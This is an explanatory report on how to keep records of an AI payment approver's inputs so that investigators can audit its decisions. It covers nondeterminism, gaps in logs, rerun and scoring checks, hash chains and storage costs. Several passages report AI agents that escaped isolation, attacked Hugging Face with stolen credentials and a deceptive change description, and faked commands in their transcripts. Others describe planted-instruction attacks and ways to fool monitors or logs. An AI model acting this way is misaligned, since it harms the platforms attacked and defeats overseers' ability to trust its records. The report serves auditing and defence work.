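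- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler bug disturbed the step that picks out the most probable tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer. An approver on one of these servers could have produced a wrong verdict, or one that the harness couldn't parse, even with the right input, model name and settings. A rerun today wouldn't reproduce the error because Anthropic has fixed the servers.

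An investigator who knew the time of the decision could at least establish that a fault was possible. That wouldn't prove the fault affected this request, since more than four in five Sonnet 4 requests were unaffected by the routing error even in the worst hour. The platform also matters, because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and the symptoms differed between them. An investigator should also check the provider's incident notices more than once. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) did not list Opus 3 among the affected models until 12 September, after the misconfiguration had been corrected.

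In a passage of the postmortem that Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic said it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. That statement is about quality and doesn't guarantee that a busy server and a quiet one will produce identical tokens.

A provider can also change its product without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, and one of its tests later showed a 3 percent drop in performance. The company reversed or fixed all three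 by 20 April.

These changes affected the working agent, but a similar change could just as easily affect an approver. A log that recorded only the model's name would have contained "Sonnet 4.6" before and after the first two changes. A copy of each request would have been far more useful, because it would have included the effort level, the system prompt and the instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. A reader would still have had to know what that last setting did.

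At first, Anthropic itself had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. A customer is in a worse position to detect such problems, but can run a fixed set of requests through the approver every day and watch for a sudden change in the approval rate. This check can show that something changed in the week the company paid the invoice, but it can't explain an individual verdict. Fu and colleagues mention earlier research that compared outputs in a similar way to detect whether a provider had substituted a cheaper model.

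### Part of the mechanism, or part of the input?

One view is that settings, model version and hardware belong to the mechanism that turns an input into a verdict. Neither a temperature of 1 nor heavy server load is a reason to pay an invoice. Someone who asks what information the approver had wants to see the payment policy, the manager's message and the bank-details lookup, all of which are in c. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that, from one user's perspective, other users' requests are a property of the system rather than an input.

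A setting that becomes part of the prompt text belongs to the input, even if it arrived in a separate field of the request. For example, Anthropic's server adds Claude's tool configuration to the system prompt.

On the opposite view, the input includes anything that can change the verdict. Joshi and colleagues ask whether "same input" should include the hardware, the software version and the make-up of the batch. If it does, a server can be deterministic even though each user sees answers to the same prompt vary. Ordinary software has a precedent in reproducible builds, which Hatta (2026) describes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. Anyone who starts from the same source code and the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The tools are declared along with the source because a different compiler can produce a different program.

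On this broader view, a customer of a hosted model never has a complete record, and the provider has one only if it logs the batch. The provider might not have to store other customers' texts, because the effect that Thinking Machines Lab describes depends on the size of the batch, not on what the other requests contain.

The choice between the two views makes little difference to most of the record, since both require the rendered input. On the narrower view, the company can keep the settings and model version in a separate field, as information about how the approver worked. On the broader view, the settings and version are as essential as the prompt, and the company also has to account for causes it can't observe. It can still measure how much those causes together make the verdict vary, using either the model's probabilities or several runs.

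### Storing probabilities or several runs

If the provider returns token probabilities, storing those of "approve" and "deny" adds only a few bytes to each record. For the invoice, 52.5 percent would show that the approval was a close call, even if the model ran at temperature zero and would have approved every time. The record has to state whether the probability was calculated before or after the temperature adjustment, because at temperature 0.2 the same scores give 62 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding.

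Using the verdict token's probability works best when the verdict comes first, as in the first stage of Claude Code's classifier, which answers with a single token. After a long chain of reasoning, that probability shows how firmly the reasoning led to the verdict, but not how likely the model was to reason that way. The company needs several complete runs to estimate that likelihood.

The number of runs needed depends on the case. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time. On average, it took 11 runs to reach 95 percent agreement, and for the less stable half of the questions even 50 were not enough. A few runs can also look more conclusive than they are. An approver that approves a request 74 percent of the time will approve it all ten times in about one of every twenty sets of ten runs.

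Extra runs are most useful at the time of the decision, when the model and its servers are in the same state. A year later, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. Running every decision eleven times would be expensive, so a company might do it only for large payments or for verdicts with middling probabilities. If the harness then uses the majority verdict, or escalates to a person when the verdicts differ, the record must include every run, because together they produced the decision.

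Joshi and colleagues argue that providers shouldn't make identical outputs their main goal, because a single repeatable answer hides the range of answers the model might give. An approver that chose "approve" by 52.5 to 47.5 would look certain in a thousand deterministic reruns. This objection holds if those reruns are the only evidence. But a company with batch-invariant software can rerun the decision with the original seed to confirm that the recorded input produced the verdict, then vary the seed to see how close the call was. The original-seed test isn't possible on a server whose rounding changes with the load.

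Their other argument is that if an approver always responds to the same text in the same way, an attacker who finds a wording that gets a fraudulent payment approved can keep using it. Randomness removes that certainty, but it helps an attacker who can keep trying. An approver that wrongly approves a request 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of approving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. The same applies to an agent that resubmits a denied action without bad intent. The approved input may be identical to the ones denied earlier, so the record of an approval should also list the earlier attempts and their verdicts.

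## How do partial records mislead investigators, and how can gaps be found?

Suppose the company kept everything the approver received for the 48,000-euro invoice, including the manager's hold on new accounts and the lookup showing that this account was new. Version 3 of the payment policy allows payments up to 50,000 euros without a second signature, and the contract lets the supplier name a new bank account on any invoice. The approver wrote that the amount was within the limit and that the contract allowed the new account, and it approved the payment.

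An investigator with this record would conclude that the approver had both the hold and the fact that triggered it, and approved anyway. If the record lacks one piece of the original input, the investigator may reach a very different conclusion. Since the approval, the company has lowered the limit to 25,000 euros in version 4 of the policy and added a contract clause requiring a phone call before the first payment to a new account.

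| Missing piece | What the investigator has instead | Wrong conclusion | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 4, with the lower limit | The approver ignored the limit | A stricter instruction about amounts |
| Contract as read | The amended contract | The approver made up a permission | A check for invented clauses |
| Manager's message | Nothing | Nobody had told the approver to wait, so the approval was reasonable | A new rule about new accounts |
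| Lookup result | Nothing | Nobody checked the account | A lookup that the agent already performs |

Neither a stricter instruction about amounts nor a second lookup would have stopped this payment. Adding a rule about new accounts would repeat an instruction the approver had already ignored.

The mistakes about the policy and the contract happen when the investigator assumes that a later version is the one the approver read. They are convincing because the investigator can quote a real document. The approver's statement about the supplier's right to name an account was accurate, but it looks like a fabrication when the investigator compares it with the amended contract.

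An investigator can also make the opposite mistake. If the manager's message is in the session transcript but was never in the rendered input, the investigator may blame the model for not following an instruction it never received.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

The approver cited the limit and the contract as reasons for its verdict, but it might have approved without the contract passage. An investigator may mistake the stated reasons for the cause, especially if the rest of the record is thin. If the investigator removes the passage from the stored input and the approver still approves in 19 of 20 runs, the contract probably did not decide the verdict.

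A diagram of the evidence doesn't solve this problem. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues point out that two runs can have the same links between claims and evidence even though the agent worked differently. The links may also be someone's interpretation. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a tool that extracts events from a transcript by fixed rules, then has a language model group them and connect claims to evidence. They advise reviewers to trust the extracted events more than the connections.

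An agent's own description can mislead a second model as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

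### Silence in a log

An investigator can fail to find an event in a log because it never happened, because nobody logged it, or because the investigator searched in the wrong place. When the lookup result is missing, the investigator assumes the lookup never happened.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor, a program that checks a sequence of events against fixed rules. The rules required an earlier approval for risky actions such as transfers and deletions. On AgentDojo, a test of whether agents resist planted instructions, the monitor flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 percent (the true rate is probably between 22 and 38 percent). The runs contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action it recognised as risky.

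The runs also had no timestamps, which made it impossible to test rules with a time limit, such as requiring consent within the past 24 hours. The missing timestamps did not cause these false alarms, because the monitor would have accepted an approval from any earlier point in the run.

AgentDojo's user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. A reader of these logs might wrongly assume that the approvals had gone missing. Kekatos and colleagues compared AgentDojo with τ-bench, in which customer-service agents must get the user's confirmation before they change a booking or an order. A search for approval tools found nothing in either set of logs, so a field for approvals would have been empty in both. But in 52.5 percent of τ-bench's 1,980 runs, the user had given permission in an ordinary message before the change.

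It also matters when an approval was given. In STAC, a collection of attacks spread over several steps, a search of the tool names found approvals in 6 of 483 runs, while a search of the users' messages found permission in 39. In only 3 of those 39 runs did the user give permission before the harmful step.

Kekatos and colleagues also describe two banking runs that resemble the invoice case. In both, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, so a log of tool names would be the same for both. In the legitimate run, the agent pays a supplier's account that appears in the transaction history, while in the other it pays an account that appears only in an attacker's email.

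When the monitor also used the lookup results and flagged only transfers to accounts that had not appeared in earlier account data, it flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11. It also caught 70.0 percent of attacks instead of 79.2 percent. The sample of harmless runs is small, but across 700 runs by many models, using the lookup results removed 75 false alarms and added none.

According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, left out the names of some files that Copilot used until Microsoft fixed the problem in 2025.

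### Finding the step that went wrong

A partial record often shows that something failed without showing where. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this with 312 artificial workflows in which an agent had to update a particular ticket, document or order. In 216 of them, a reference to the wrong item entered at one step and took effect several steps later. The update succeeded, and only a final check revealed the mistake. Five language models then read records of these runs with different fields removed.

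With the full record, the models identified the step where the failure originated in 34 to 97 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. The models still detected nearly every failure, but found its origin in at most 0.5 percent of cases. When the record lacked only the references the agent selected, no model found the origin of any failure.

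No reader could have settled the question from some of these records. Zhu and Pu had built the faulty runs in pairs that differed only in where the wrong reference entered, so hiding the reference made the two records in each pair identical. The correct response was that the evidence was insufficient, but two of the five models named a single step every time, even when the prompt told them to check first whether it was sufficient. An investigator who asks a model where the invoice decision went wrong may therefore get a definite answer that the record can't support.

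*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on inputs in 220 real failures of agent systems. A model identified the decisive step in 30 percent of cases with the full record and in 17 percent without the agents' inputs and the system description. The researchers also examined 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier benchmark that keeps only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21 percent of them from those logs.

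Chen and colleagues place the decisive step where the failure becomes inevitable. If a later checker was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, the checker is at fault. In the invoice case, the approver would be at fault if it had the information it needed to catch the problem, but a record of outputs alone can't show whether it had that information.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested a much fuller record. Their software writes an entry whenever the harness moves information, for example when it adds a tool's result to the prompt, compacts the history, stores a memory or hands work to another agent. Each entry identifies the pieces of text that went in and came out, their sources, and any approval in force. To find the cause of a bad action, a program follows the identifiers backwards from that action.

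They ran 240 sequences of agent steps and planted faults in half of them, with 20 examples each of six kinds:

- instructions from an attacker with a false source label
- user constraints lost in compaction
- memory notes that implied too much authority
- approvals reused after a rollback
- old KV caches that survived a rollback
- subagents that exceeded their permissions

| Record | Faulty step found |
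|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry traces | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Every transfer of information | 98.3% |
| Every transfer, without sources and links between pieces of text | 48.3% |
| Every transfer, without approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% |
| Every transfer, without comparisons of text before and after rewriting | 83.3% |

The standard traces also led to false alarms on 35 percent of the harmless runs, because they held no lasting record of approvals. Kekatos's replay had much the same problem.

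Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were built to catch, so the 98.3 percent is weak evidence of how often such records would explain real failures. Success seems to have depended mostly on whether the record had the right field. There were 120 faults, 20 of each of six kinds. The log of tool calls was enough to locate 20, as many as in one kind, and the full record without the comparisons of rewritten text was enough to locate 100, as many as in five.

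None of the planted faults resembles the invoice decision made with its full input. If the manager's hold reached the approver intact, every transfer worked correctly. Investigators could then use the records to implicate the model only by ruling out the other causes.

### Long records can mislead too

A fuller record is also longer, which can make the decisive step harder to find. Even with the full record, the model in Chen's test missed that step in 70 percent of cases. Experts also found the task difficult. When they first labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

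Specialised methods help somewhat. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards along the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0 percent of one set of failures and 29.1 percent of a harder one. Its misses were usually only a few steps off. Larger models alone did not reliably solve the problem.

People who watch an agent work also miss things. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants supervised an agent that used a computer for them. On one task, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. On another, the agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington, and only two participants noticed, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment and the other because the software prompted them. The participants were supervising live rather than reading a finished record, but an investigator has to spot the same kind of small, consequential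 assumption.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of one chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. In another analysis, it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no team could have read the material in the six days available.

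Cutting down a long record makes it more misleading. In Chen's experiment, records that included inputs produced nearly twice as many correct answers as shorter records of the same failures without them. It is better to organise the material. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept the model the same but turned each log into a graph of which steps influenced which. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 46.4 to 55.2 percent. The model could still check the graph against the original log.

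Kim and colleagues suggest that reviewers start from a claim, such as "the account is valid", and work back to the evidence for it instead of reading the whole session. For the invoice, a reviewer would go straight from the claim to the lookup. But if the lookup's result is missing from the record, an index can't recover it.

### Rerunning decisions from the record

A company can check its records for gaps by rebuilding the approver's inputs from them and running the decisions again. Some verdicts would change even with a perfect record, so the company first has to measure that variation.

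Suppose the company selects 200 decisions. As it makes each one, it sends the approver the same input a second time and ignores the second verdict. These live duplicates differ from the original verdicts in 20 cases, or 10 percent. Later the same day, the company rebuilds the 200 inputs using only the record and runs them once each. Now 46 verdicts differ from the originals, or 23 percent. The excess is 13 percentage points, calculated like the stricter version of Yorke's measure, with the live duplicates as the baseline. Its approximate 95 percent range is

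0.13 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.13 ± 0.07

or roughly 6 to 20 points. The formula treats the two comparisons as independent. Because both use the same 200 decisions, a paired calculation would be more accurate and usually gives a slightly narrower range.

The result means that either the rebuilt inputs differ from the originals in a way that affects verdicts, or something else changed between the runs. The provider might have updated the model, for example, so the company should do both runs on the same day. The test doesn't identify the missing piece or show which of the 46 changes it caused, since about 20 would probably have occurred anyway. A sensible next step is to run each of the 46 rebuilt inputs ten more times. If the approver originally approved a payment but denies the rebuilt version every time, that payment is a good place to start looking for the missing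 piece.

If the company can keep the exact requests for a day, it should also compare their text with the rebuilt inputs. This would reveal a missing sentence even if the sentence didn't affect the verdict. But it can't detect a difference outside the text, such as the old KV cache in Zhang and Yang's experiment. A live duplicate that continues from the same cache would tend to repeat the original error, while a rebuilt input run in a new session would not.

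Rerunning easily misses rare gaps. With 20 changes among the live duplicates, 34 of the rebuilt decisions would have to change before the range excluded zero. If a missing document changes only one verdict in a hundred, the company would need about 7,200 decisions to distinguish that excess from noise. It can improve its chances by choosing close calls, where a missing sentence is more likely to change the verdict.

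The test also can't detect missing text that the approver disregarded. In the invoice case, the approver approved the payment despite the manager's hold. If the record lacks the manager's message, the rebuilt input will probably lead to an approval too. The result then matches the original, even though the missing message contains the most important sentence for the investigation. A record that has the right text but not its source will also pass, because the approver receives the same input either way.

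### Scoring the recorded output

Investigators can also test the record by calculating how probable the recorded output is given the recorded input, without generating a new verdict. If the output refers to something the input doesn't contain, its probability should be unusually low.

The company joins the recorded input and output and feeds them through a trusted copy of the model. At each position in the output, the company looks up the probability of the token that the approver actually produced. The average surprise is

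S = −(1/n) Σ ln P(y_i | c, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where c is the recorded input and y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the recorded output. As *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sets out, a single pass through the model gives the probabilities at every position. This is faster than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

Suppose the approver had written 200 tokens of reasoning, including "the hold does not apply". The word "hold" might have a probability of 0.3 at that point with the manager's message in the input, but 0.0001 without it. Omitting the message would then raise S by only ln(3000) / 200, or 0.04, which could easily be mistaken for noise. The company should therefore look at the most surprising individual tokens as well as the average.

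Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of scoring in *DiFR* so that customers could check that a provider was running the model it had advertised. They knew the input and tested for faults in the model or its settings, but a company looking for gaps in a record has to know the model and settings and test the input. Karvonen and colleagues did not remove passages from the input, so we don't yet know how well the method finds such gaps.

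Their experiments show that under good conditions, when the verifier knows the random seed, it can work out which token the decoder should have drawn at each position. The decoder they studied adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same noise, so the only remaining differences come from small numerical variations. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the gap between the two tokens' totals shows how serious the discrepancy is.

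With this method, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Subtler faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Without the seed, the verifier must use the average surprise instead, which takes five to ten times as many samples for some faults.

If the approver answers with a single token, each decision provides little evidence for this test. If "deny" had a probability of 10 percent given the recorded input, a denial would be unusual but not suspicious. The company would have to look at many decisions together. For instance, verdicts with a calculated probability of 10 percent should occur about one time in ten. A much higher share would suggest that the calculation is missing something the approver had.

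To run this check, the company needs the model's weights or a provider that will score a given text, along with any hidden reasoning that came before the verdict. The verifier's hardware can also affect the result. On one of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, ordinary differences between chips were large enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A surprising output might also come from a wrong setting in the record rather than from missing text.

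A good score doesn't prove that the record is genuine. Karvonen and colleagues warn that some checks show only that a text is consistent with the model's internal calculations, and someone could arrange that for a text the model never generated. Similarly, a false input could make a real output look natural. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a dishonest provider could adjust the temperature until the average surprise looked normal, although the check with a shared seed still exposed the fault.

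In the invoice case, the approver's explanation never mentions the manager's hold. The explanation could be equally probable with or without the manager's message, so this test would probably miss the gap too.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Companies often use a hash chain to protect logs against tampering. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Removing an entry from the middle causes a similar mismatch. To detect the removal of the latest entries, the company also has to keep the most recent hash somewhere else.

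A hash chain protects only the entries in the log. Suppose the company's logger records only tool calls and verdicts. Its entries for the invoice contain the lookup, the proposal to pay and the approval, each with a correct hash. The manager's message was neither a tool call nor a verdict, so the logger never recorded it, and the chain will still pass every check years later.

Shah and Kathrotia list ways an attacker could cause the same kind of gap on purpose. The attacker might steer the agent to a channel that nobody logs, trick a model that extracts information for the log into leaving something out, or flood the system until the log's buffer overflows. Signed hash chains reveal later edits and deletions, but Shah and Kathrotia still count unlogged channels and flooding as open problems. Many systems may lack even this protection, since Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident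 logs in the work they surveyed.

An intact log can also contain a false entry. Some of the agents METR investigated had learned to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR estimates that at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all of them small and apparently experimental. Hashing these entries would not expose the substitution, because the recorded command was already wrong when it was hashed.

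Kekatos and colleagues produced another kind of false evidence by planting one line that looked like an entry in the account data. The line made their monitor treat the attacker's account as known in 94 percent of 403 transfers that it would otherwise have flagged. They prevented this by accepting an account only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. For the invoice, the record should therefore link each lookup result to the call that produced it.

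An investigator needs a second source to find out what never entered a log. METR had both the messages that agents had left on a shared board and the agents' transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, it concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of their agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent entries.

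Selecting records can also leave gaps. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. METR substantially expanded and revised its report over two return visits. A company that keeps full records only for denied payments would have a similar problem, because nobody could use them to investigate a wrong approval.

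For payments, the bank statement can serve as the second source. The company can pick 100 payments from it and look for the approval record of each. If seven have no record, either those payments bypassed the approver or their records are missing. This check finds missing decisions but not missing parts of an input. To find missing parts, the company can take instructions that should have applied from the manager's sent mail and search for them in the rendered inputs.

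The software that keeps the record can make known gaps visible. Kim and colleagues found that the hooks they used to capture a session might miss some tool calls, so they also keep the full transcript. Their program writes an entry about any missing or unfamiliar line instead of silently skipping it. A deliberate redaction should likewise leave a mark in place of the text. Without one, an investigator who finds no hold from the manager can't tell whether someone removed it from the record or the approver never received it.

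## What does it cost to store the whole input?

Suppose the approver in the invoice case reads 60,000 tokens for each decision and makes 100,000 decisions a day. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a proposal for a database of agent sessions, assumes about four bytes of text per token. At that rate, one input takes 240 kilobytes, a day's inputs take 24 gigabytes and a year's take 8.8 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

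The number of bytes per token depends somewhat on the model. Anthropic notes that Claude models since Opus 4.7 may split the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens, which would reduce four bytes of text per token to about three. A company that also wants the exact tokens has to store their numbers, which take another four bytes each as 32-bit integers.

### Storage compared with running the model

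Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists a Standard class rate equivalent to $0.02 per gibibyte a month (a gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte). At that rate, keeping a full year's inputs costs about $163 a month, or $1,960 a year.

Having a model read the same tokens costs far more than storing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 for tokens the server can reuse from its cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million.

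| | One decision | A year's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the input for a year | $0.00005 | $1,960 |
| Reading it with Fable 5.2, entirely from the cache | $0.012 | $438,000 |
| Reading it with Sonnet 5.5 | $0.12 | $4.4 million |
| Reading it with Fable 5.2 at full price | $0.48 | $17.5 million |

Reading the input costs over 200 times as much as storing it for a year, even in the cheapest case. Rerunning a single decision 11 times on Fable 5.2 at full price costs about $5.30, roughly the same as storing all of a day's inputs for a year.

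Storage is getting more expensive. Kannisto (2026), in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*, announced that his storage company would raise its rate from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte a month because the price of large hard drives had more than tripled in a year. But even if Google's storage rate tripled, reading an input with Fable 5.2 at full price would still cost about 3,000 times as much as storing it.

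The charge for writing files can exceed the cost of storing them. Keeping a year's inputs in Archive, Google's cheapest storage class, costs only about $117 a year. But Google also charges $0.05 per thousand files written there, so a company that saves each input as its own file pays another $1,825 a year, which cancels nearly all the savings from using Archive. Bundling a thousand inputs into each file makes this charge negligible.

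### Why ordinary logs repeat themselves

Each request to a model usually contains the whole conversation so far, so a log of complete requests stores the same text again and again. Suppose the purchasing agent's session includes 50 approvals, and the approver's input grows steadily from 10,000 tokens to 60,000. Full copies of the inputs take

4 × 50 × (10,000 + 60,000) / 2 = 7,000,000 bytes

or 7 megabytes. If nothing drops out of the context along the way, the last input contains all the others. Storing each piece of text once takes

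4 × 60,000 = 240,000 bytes

which is 29 times less. The gap widens as the session goes on, because each new copy is longer than the one before. With 100 approvals at the same pace, the full copies would take about 24 megabytes.

Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured this repetition in eight software frameworks for building agents. In one test, an agent read the same two-kilobyte status file 200 times, for a total of 400 kilobytes. LangGraph, which saved the full history at every step, left 323 megabytes on the disk. The researchers also replayed one recorded session through the seven frameworks that save anything. The stored data ranged from 1.03 to 6.86 times the size of the content, depending on the framework.

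An outside logger can make the repetition worse. *Hearsay* (2026) describes one that saved a new copy of an agent's log whenever the log changed. Two of the three agents in the test rewrote their entire log at every step, and the raw copies came to 7.61 times the size of the agents' own records. Storing each copy only from the point where it first differed from the previous one reduced this to 1.95 times. The audit log was 1.08 times the size of those records.

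Averages are a poor basis for planning disk space. In a working system for supply-chain quotes, Yu and colleagues found that the median task left 715 kilobytes of data, but one task in ten left 81 megabytes or more. Zheng and Yang estimate that a model provider's one-gigawatt data centre, running at full capacity, would write about 35 petabytes a day if it logged every request and response in full.

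### Storing each piece once

To avoid the repetition, the harness can divide each input into pieces, such as the system prompt, each message and each tool result, and compute a hash of each one. It saves a piece under its hash only if the store doesn't already have it. The record of the decision is then a list of hashes in order, along with the role markers, the settings and the verdict. To rebuild the input, a program fetches the pieces and joins them.

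The lists also take up some space. If the 50-approval session starts with one large piece and gains one with each later approval, its records contain 1,275 hashes in total. At 32 bytes each, they add about 41 kilobytes to the 240.

Saving only the newest turn each time fails when the harness changes earlier text, for example by compacting it. Zheng and Yang report such changes in 80 percent of sessions on the model service they run. The true share may be lower, since only 36 percent of the 5,951 sessions they sampled split into several versions, but even 36 percent is too many to ignore. If records refer to messages by hash, a compaction adds one new piece to store, the summary. Later records list the summary, and earlier records still point to the original messages.

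Small differences can stop this method from saving space. If the harness writes the current time into a 10,000-token system prompt, the prompt gets a new hash at every approval, and 50 approvals leave 50 copies in the store, or 2 megabytes. Storing the time as a separate piece solves this.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to data that the seven frameworks had already saved, moving every text longer than about a kilobyte into a shared store and compressing it. The data shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 files passed the restoration tests. However, the saved data didn't always include the whole input. Six of the frameworks had kept the full conversation, but only two of those had also kept the system prompt. LangGraph had no system prompt in this test, and the other three left theirs in the program's code, so an approver relying on the saved data could be missing the payment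 policy.

Ordinary compression also removes much of the repetition. Zheng and Yang shrank data from their service 20-fold with Zstandard, a common compression program. Yu and colleagues got smaller files from compression than from shared pieces, but a reader has to unpack the whole archive to see any of it. A company could store recent records as shared pieces and compress the older ones.

The main risk of sharing is that losing one piece damages many records. The opening piece of the session is part of the input to all 50 approvals. If every session uses the same payment policy, that text is part of the input to all 36.5 million decisions in a year. The hash can't restore a damaged piece, so the company should keep extra copies in separate places. Three copies of every piece would take 720 kilobytes for the session, about a tenth of the space that full copies of the inputs would take.

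The store can delete a piece only when no remaining record refers to it. A mistake in counting those references could destroy text that thousands of records still need.

Very small files can cost a lot to store for their size. Some of the cheaper classes of Amazon's storage service bill every file as at least 128 kilobytes, according to the service's price page, AWS's *Amazon S3*. A typical new piece in the session is about 4 kilobytes, so Amazon would charge for 32 times its size in those classes. Packing many pieces into one file avoids this.

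### How small a record can be

Shah and Kathrotia designed much smaller records, with one entry for each time the harness moves information. Over 20,000 trials, each entry averaged 524 bytes, from 421 for an incoming observation to 711 for an action, so a thousand entries take about half a megabyte. Writing an entry typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds, which hardly slows the agent down.

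But these entries contain mostly hashes, labels and pointers, while the full text is in a separate store. A 60,000-token input is about 460 times the size of an average entry. A company that kept only the entries could trace where a passage came from but not read it. Shah and Kathrotia add that if text from a session goes into an agent's long-term memory, the company must keep the original turns for as long as the memory exists, so that the pointers still lead to them.

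### Keeping fewer inputs, or keeping them for less time

The usual ways to save space are to delete records sooner or to keep only some of them. The table shows what each would cost for the 100,000 daily decisions if full copies are stored at Google's Standard rate. It assumes that the approver denies 1 percent of requests, which is about the share denied in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex.

| What the company keeps | Space | Cost per year | What it loses |
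|---|---|---|---|
| Every input for a year | 8.8 TB | $1,960 | Disputes that arise after a year |
| Every input for 30 days | 720 GB | $160 | Disputes that arise after a month |
| A random 1 percent for a year | 88 GB | $20 | 99 percent of disputed decisions |
| Denials only, for a year | 88 GB | $20 | Every wrongful approval |
| The 5 percent with the highest stakes, for seven years | 3.1 TB | $690 | Decisions that seemed minor at the time |

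A 30-day retention limit would have been enough for the invoice, but a seven-day limit would not, since the supplier wrote after two weeks. Google's Archive class charges for at least 365 days of storage, so deleting data sooner saves nothing. Anthropic retains data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

Random sampling works well for measuring the approver as a whole. A sample of 1 percent provides 1,000 inputs a day, more than enough for the rerun test with 200 decisions. But the sample is nearly useless for investigating a particular payment. If the approver wrongly approves 20 payments in a year, the sample has only an 18 percent chance of including the input for any of them.

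Keeping only denials helps the company find attacks and needless blocks, but not wrongful approvals. If one approval in a thousand is wrong, the company makes 99 such mistakes a day and discards the evidence for all of them. Keeping only approvals would preserve that evidence, but it would save just 1 percent of the space and lose the denials that came before a successful retry.

A company that keeps only high-stakes inputs has to recognise the stakes at the time of the decision. It would probably keep the input for a payment of 48,000 euros, but if a fraudster split that payment into 24 invoices of 2,000 euros, it might not keep the input for any of them. Keeping every input for a short time doesn't require the company to judge the stakes in advance, but someone has to notice the problem before the inputs are deleted.

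For about $840 a year, the company can keep every input for 30 days, then delete all but the high-stakes ones and any that someone has questioned. Keeping every input for seven years would cost about $13,700 a year, which is still less than 0.1 percent of the full price of reading a year's inputs with Fable 5.2. For text, then, storage cost is hardly a reason to choose one policy over the other.

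### Screenshots, document collections and databases

Some approvers judge actions on a screen, and images take much more space than text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots for a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. If each of the 100,000 daily decisions involved ten screenshots of one megabyte, a year of screenshots would take up 365 terabytes and cost about $82,000 a year to store. That is almost a fifth of the cost of reading the text inputs from the cache with Fable 5.2.

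The harness can't take a screenshot again later, because the screen will have changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions or only the differences between successive screenshots. Storing differences is safer, because cropping requires someone to choose which regions to keep before anyone knows which will matter.

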